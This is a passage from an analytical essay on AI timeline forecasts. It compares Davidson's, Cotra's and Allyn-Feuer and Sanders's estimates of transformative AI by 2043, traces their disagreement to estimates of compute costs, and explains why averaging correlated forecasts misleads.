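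Like Davidson's model, other base-rate models give lower probabilities than Cotra's. In Epoch AI's review, a model that builds on Hanson's growth modes gives an 8% chance by 2050, and so does one that estimates how many of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made. Cotra's model gives 47%.

Forecasters' past errors can also serve as a base rate, but the result depends on which forecasts are chosen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, made between 1940 and 2023, and grade 27 of them as too optimistic. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a mathematics gold medal by 2025 made the opposite mistake. Which record is relevant depends on whether the work AI still can't do is more like driving, where practice is slow and rare situations matter, or more like mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer.

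### An even chance by 2043, or almost none

Davidson's takeoff model and the ten steps of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give probabilities for nearly the same year that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The next table starts with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% and replaces their assumptions with Davidson's one at a time. Each step that Davidson doesn't consider an obstacle gets a probability of 100%.

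| Change | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| The target doesn't include robots | 0.7% |
| Regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and depressions cause no delay | 1.8% |
| Running a system costs less than $25 an hour | 11% |
| There are enough chips and power | 24% |
| AI can learn fast enough | 60% |

The remaining 60% is their estimate of the chance that someone will invent the algorithms. It is close to Davidson's 50% partly by coincidence, because his uncertainty is mostly about how much computation training needs, while theirs is about whether researchers will find the right methods.

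The step about running costs makes the biggest difference. Davidson uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and notes that a chip delivering a tenth of that rents for $1 an hour, so a brain's worth of computation costs about $10 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which would cost $3 million an hour at the same rental price.

That estimate also largely determines the step about chips. They think manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion, and they name computing and power needs as their largest uncertainty there. Together, the two steps account for a factor of about 14 in the 150-fold gap between 0.4% and 60%. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the gap therefore comes from disagreement over how much computation a human-level system needs to run.

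Davidson's low estimate of the running cost is also uncertain. He accepts that demand for chips could raise their price, and that the first system able to do a job may be very expensive. Still, the abilities of existing AI systems that use far less computation suggest that his estimate is closer.

Accepting his view only on running costs and chips gives about 5%, still far below his 50%. Part of the remaining difference comes from things his model leaves out. Applying their five kinds of disruption to his 50% would cut it to 19%, although that probably overstates the effect of short delays.

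The two sides disagree less about the longer term than these numbers suggest, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider their demanding version of AGI rather likely by 2100. However, Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues for a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043. Like Davidson's forecast, this estimate is based on the view that computation is the main influence on progress, so it only weakly confirms his.

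### Why a simple average misleads

The 50% and 0.4% forecasts have different targets, so averaging them doesn't give the probability of any definite event. The result also depends on the formula. The ordinary average is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds, another standard method, gives 6%.

The same problem affects dates. The 2023 survey's median was 2047 for its question about tasks and 2116 for its question about occupations. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that treating the questions as the same and combining the answers gives a median of 2073, more than twenty-five years from either.

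A combined forecast also depends on how much weight each forecast gets. Staff at Epoch AI rated how far they trusted five models, and the weighted average had a median of 2089. A similar average of five forecasts based on judgement had a median of 2045. Individual employees weighted the same models differently. One gave 83% of the weight to Cotra's model, which implies a combined median in the 2060s, while another gave half to Davidson's base rates, which puts the median after 2100. Epoch AI advises readers not to take such averages very seriously.

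Averaging works best when forecasters make separate mistakes. Suppose ten forecasts are each typically wrong by twenty years. If their errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by about six years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average is typically wrong by sixteen years, only four fewer than a single forecast.

These forecasts draw on one another. Davidson built his takeoff model on Cotra's framework, and both use Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed. Cotra, Karnofsky, Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Davidson's 2023 work. Cotra and Grace commented on his 2021 report, and Hanson reviewed it. This feedback probably improved the forecasts, but it also spread the same evidence and assumptions among them. Cotra and Davidson both assumed that algorithms would improve much more slowly than researchers later measured, so averaging their dates would not have corrected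 this error.

Forecasts based on judgement may already be influenced by the models. A commenter on Epoch AI's *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence* wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches are, and assumed that Metaculus users take the models into account. Epoch AI's two averages also overlap directly, because one includes Cotra's model and the other includes the personal dates she reached by updating it.

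Recent agreement on earlier dates also calls for caution. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts and finds that all five have shortened their estimates, but none looks especially reliable. The groups were all watching the same language models improve, so their revisions are not independent evidence.

It is safer to combine only forecasts of the same event, and to count forecasts built on the same model as a single opinion, even if their inputs differ. Where two groups still disagree, identifying the input that causes the disagreement is more useful than averaging their dates. Davidson disagrees with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about how much computation is needed to run a human-level system, which can be measured more accurately with each new AI model that takes over a real job.
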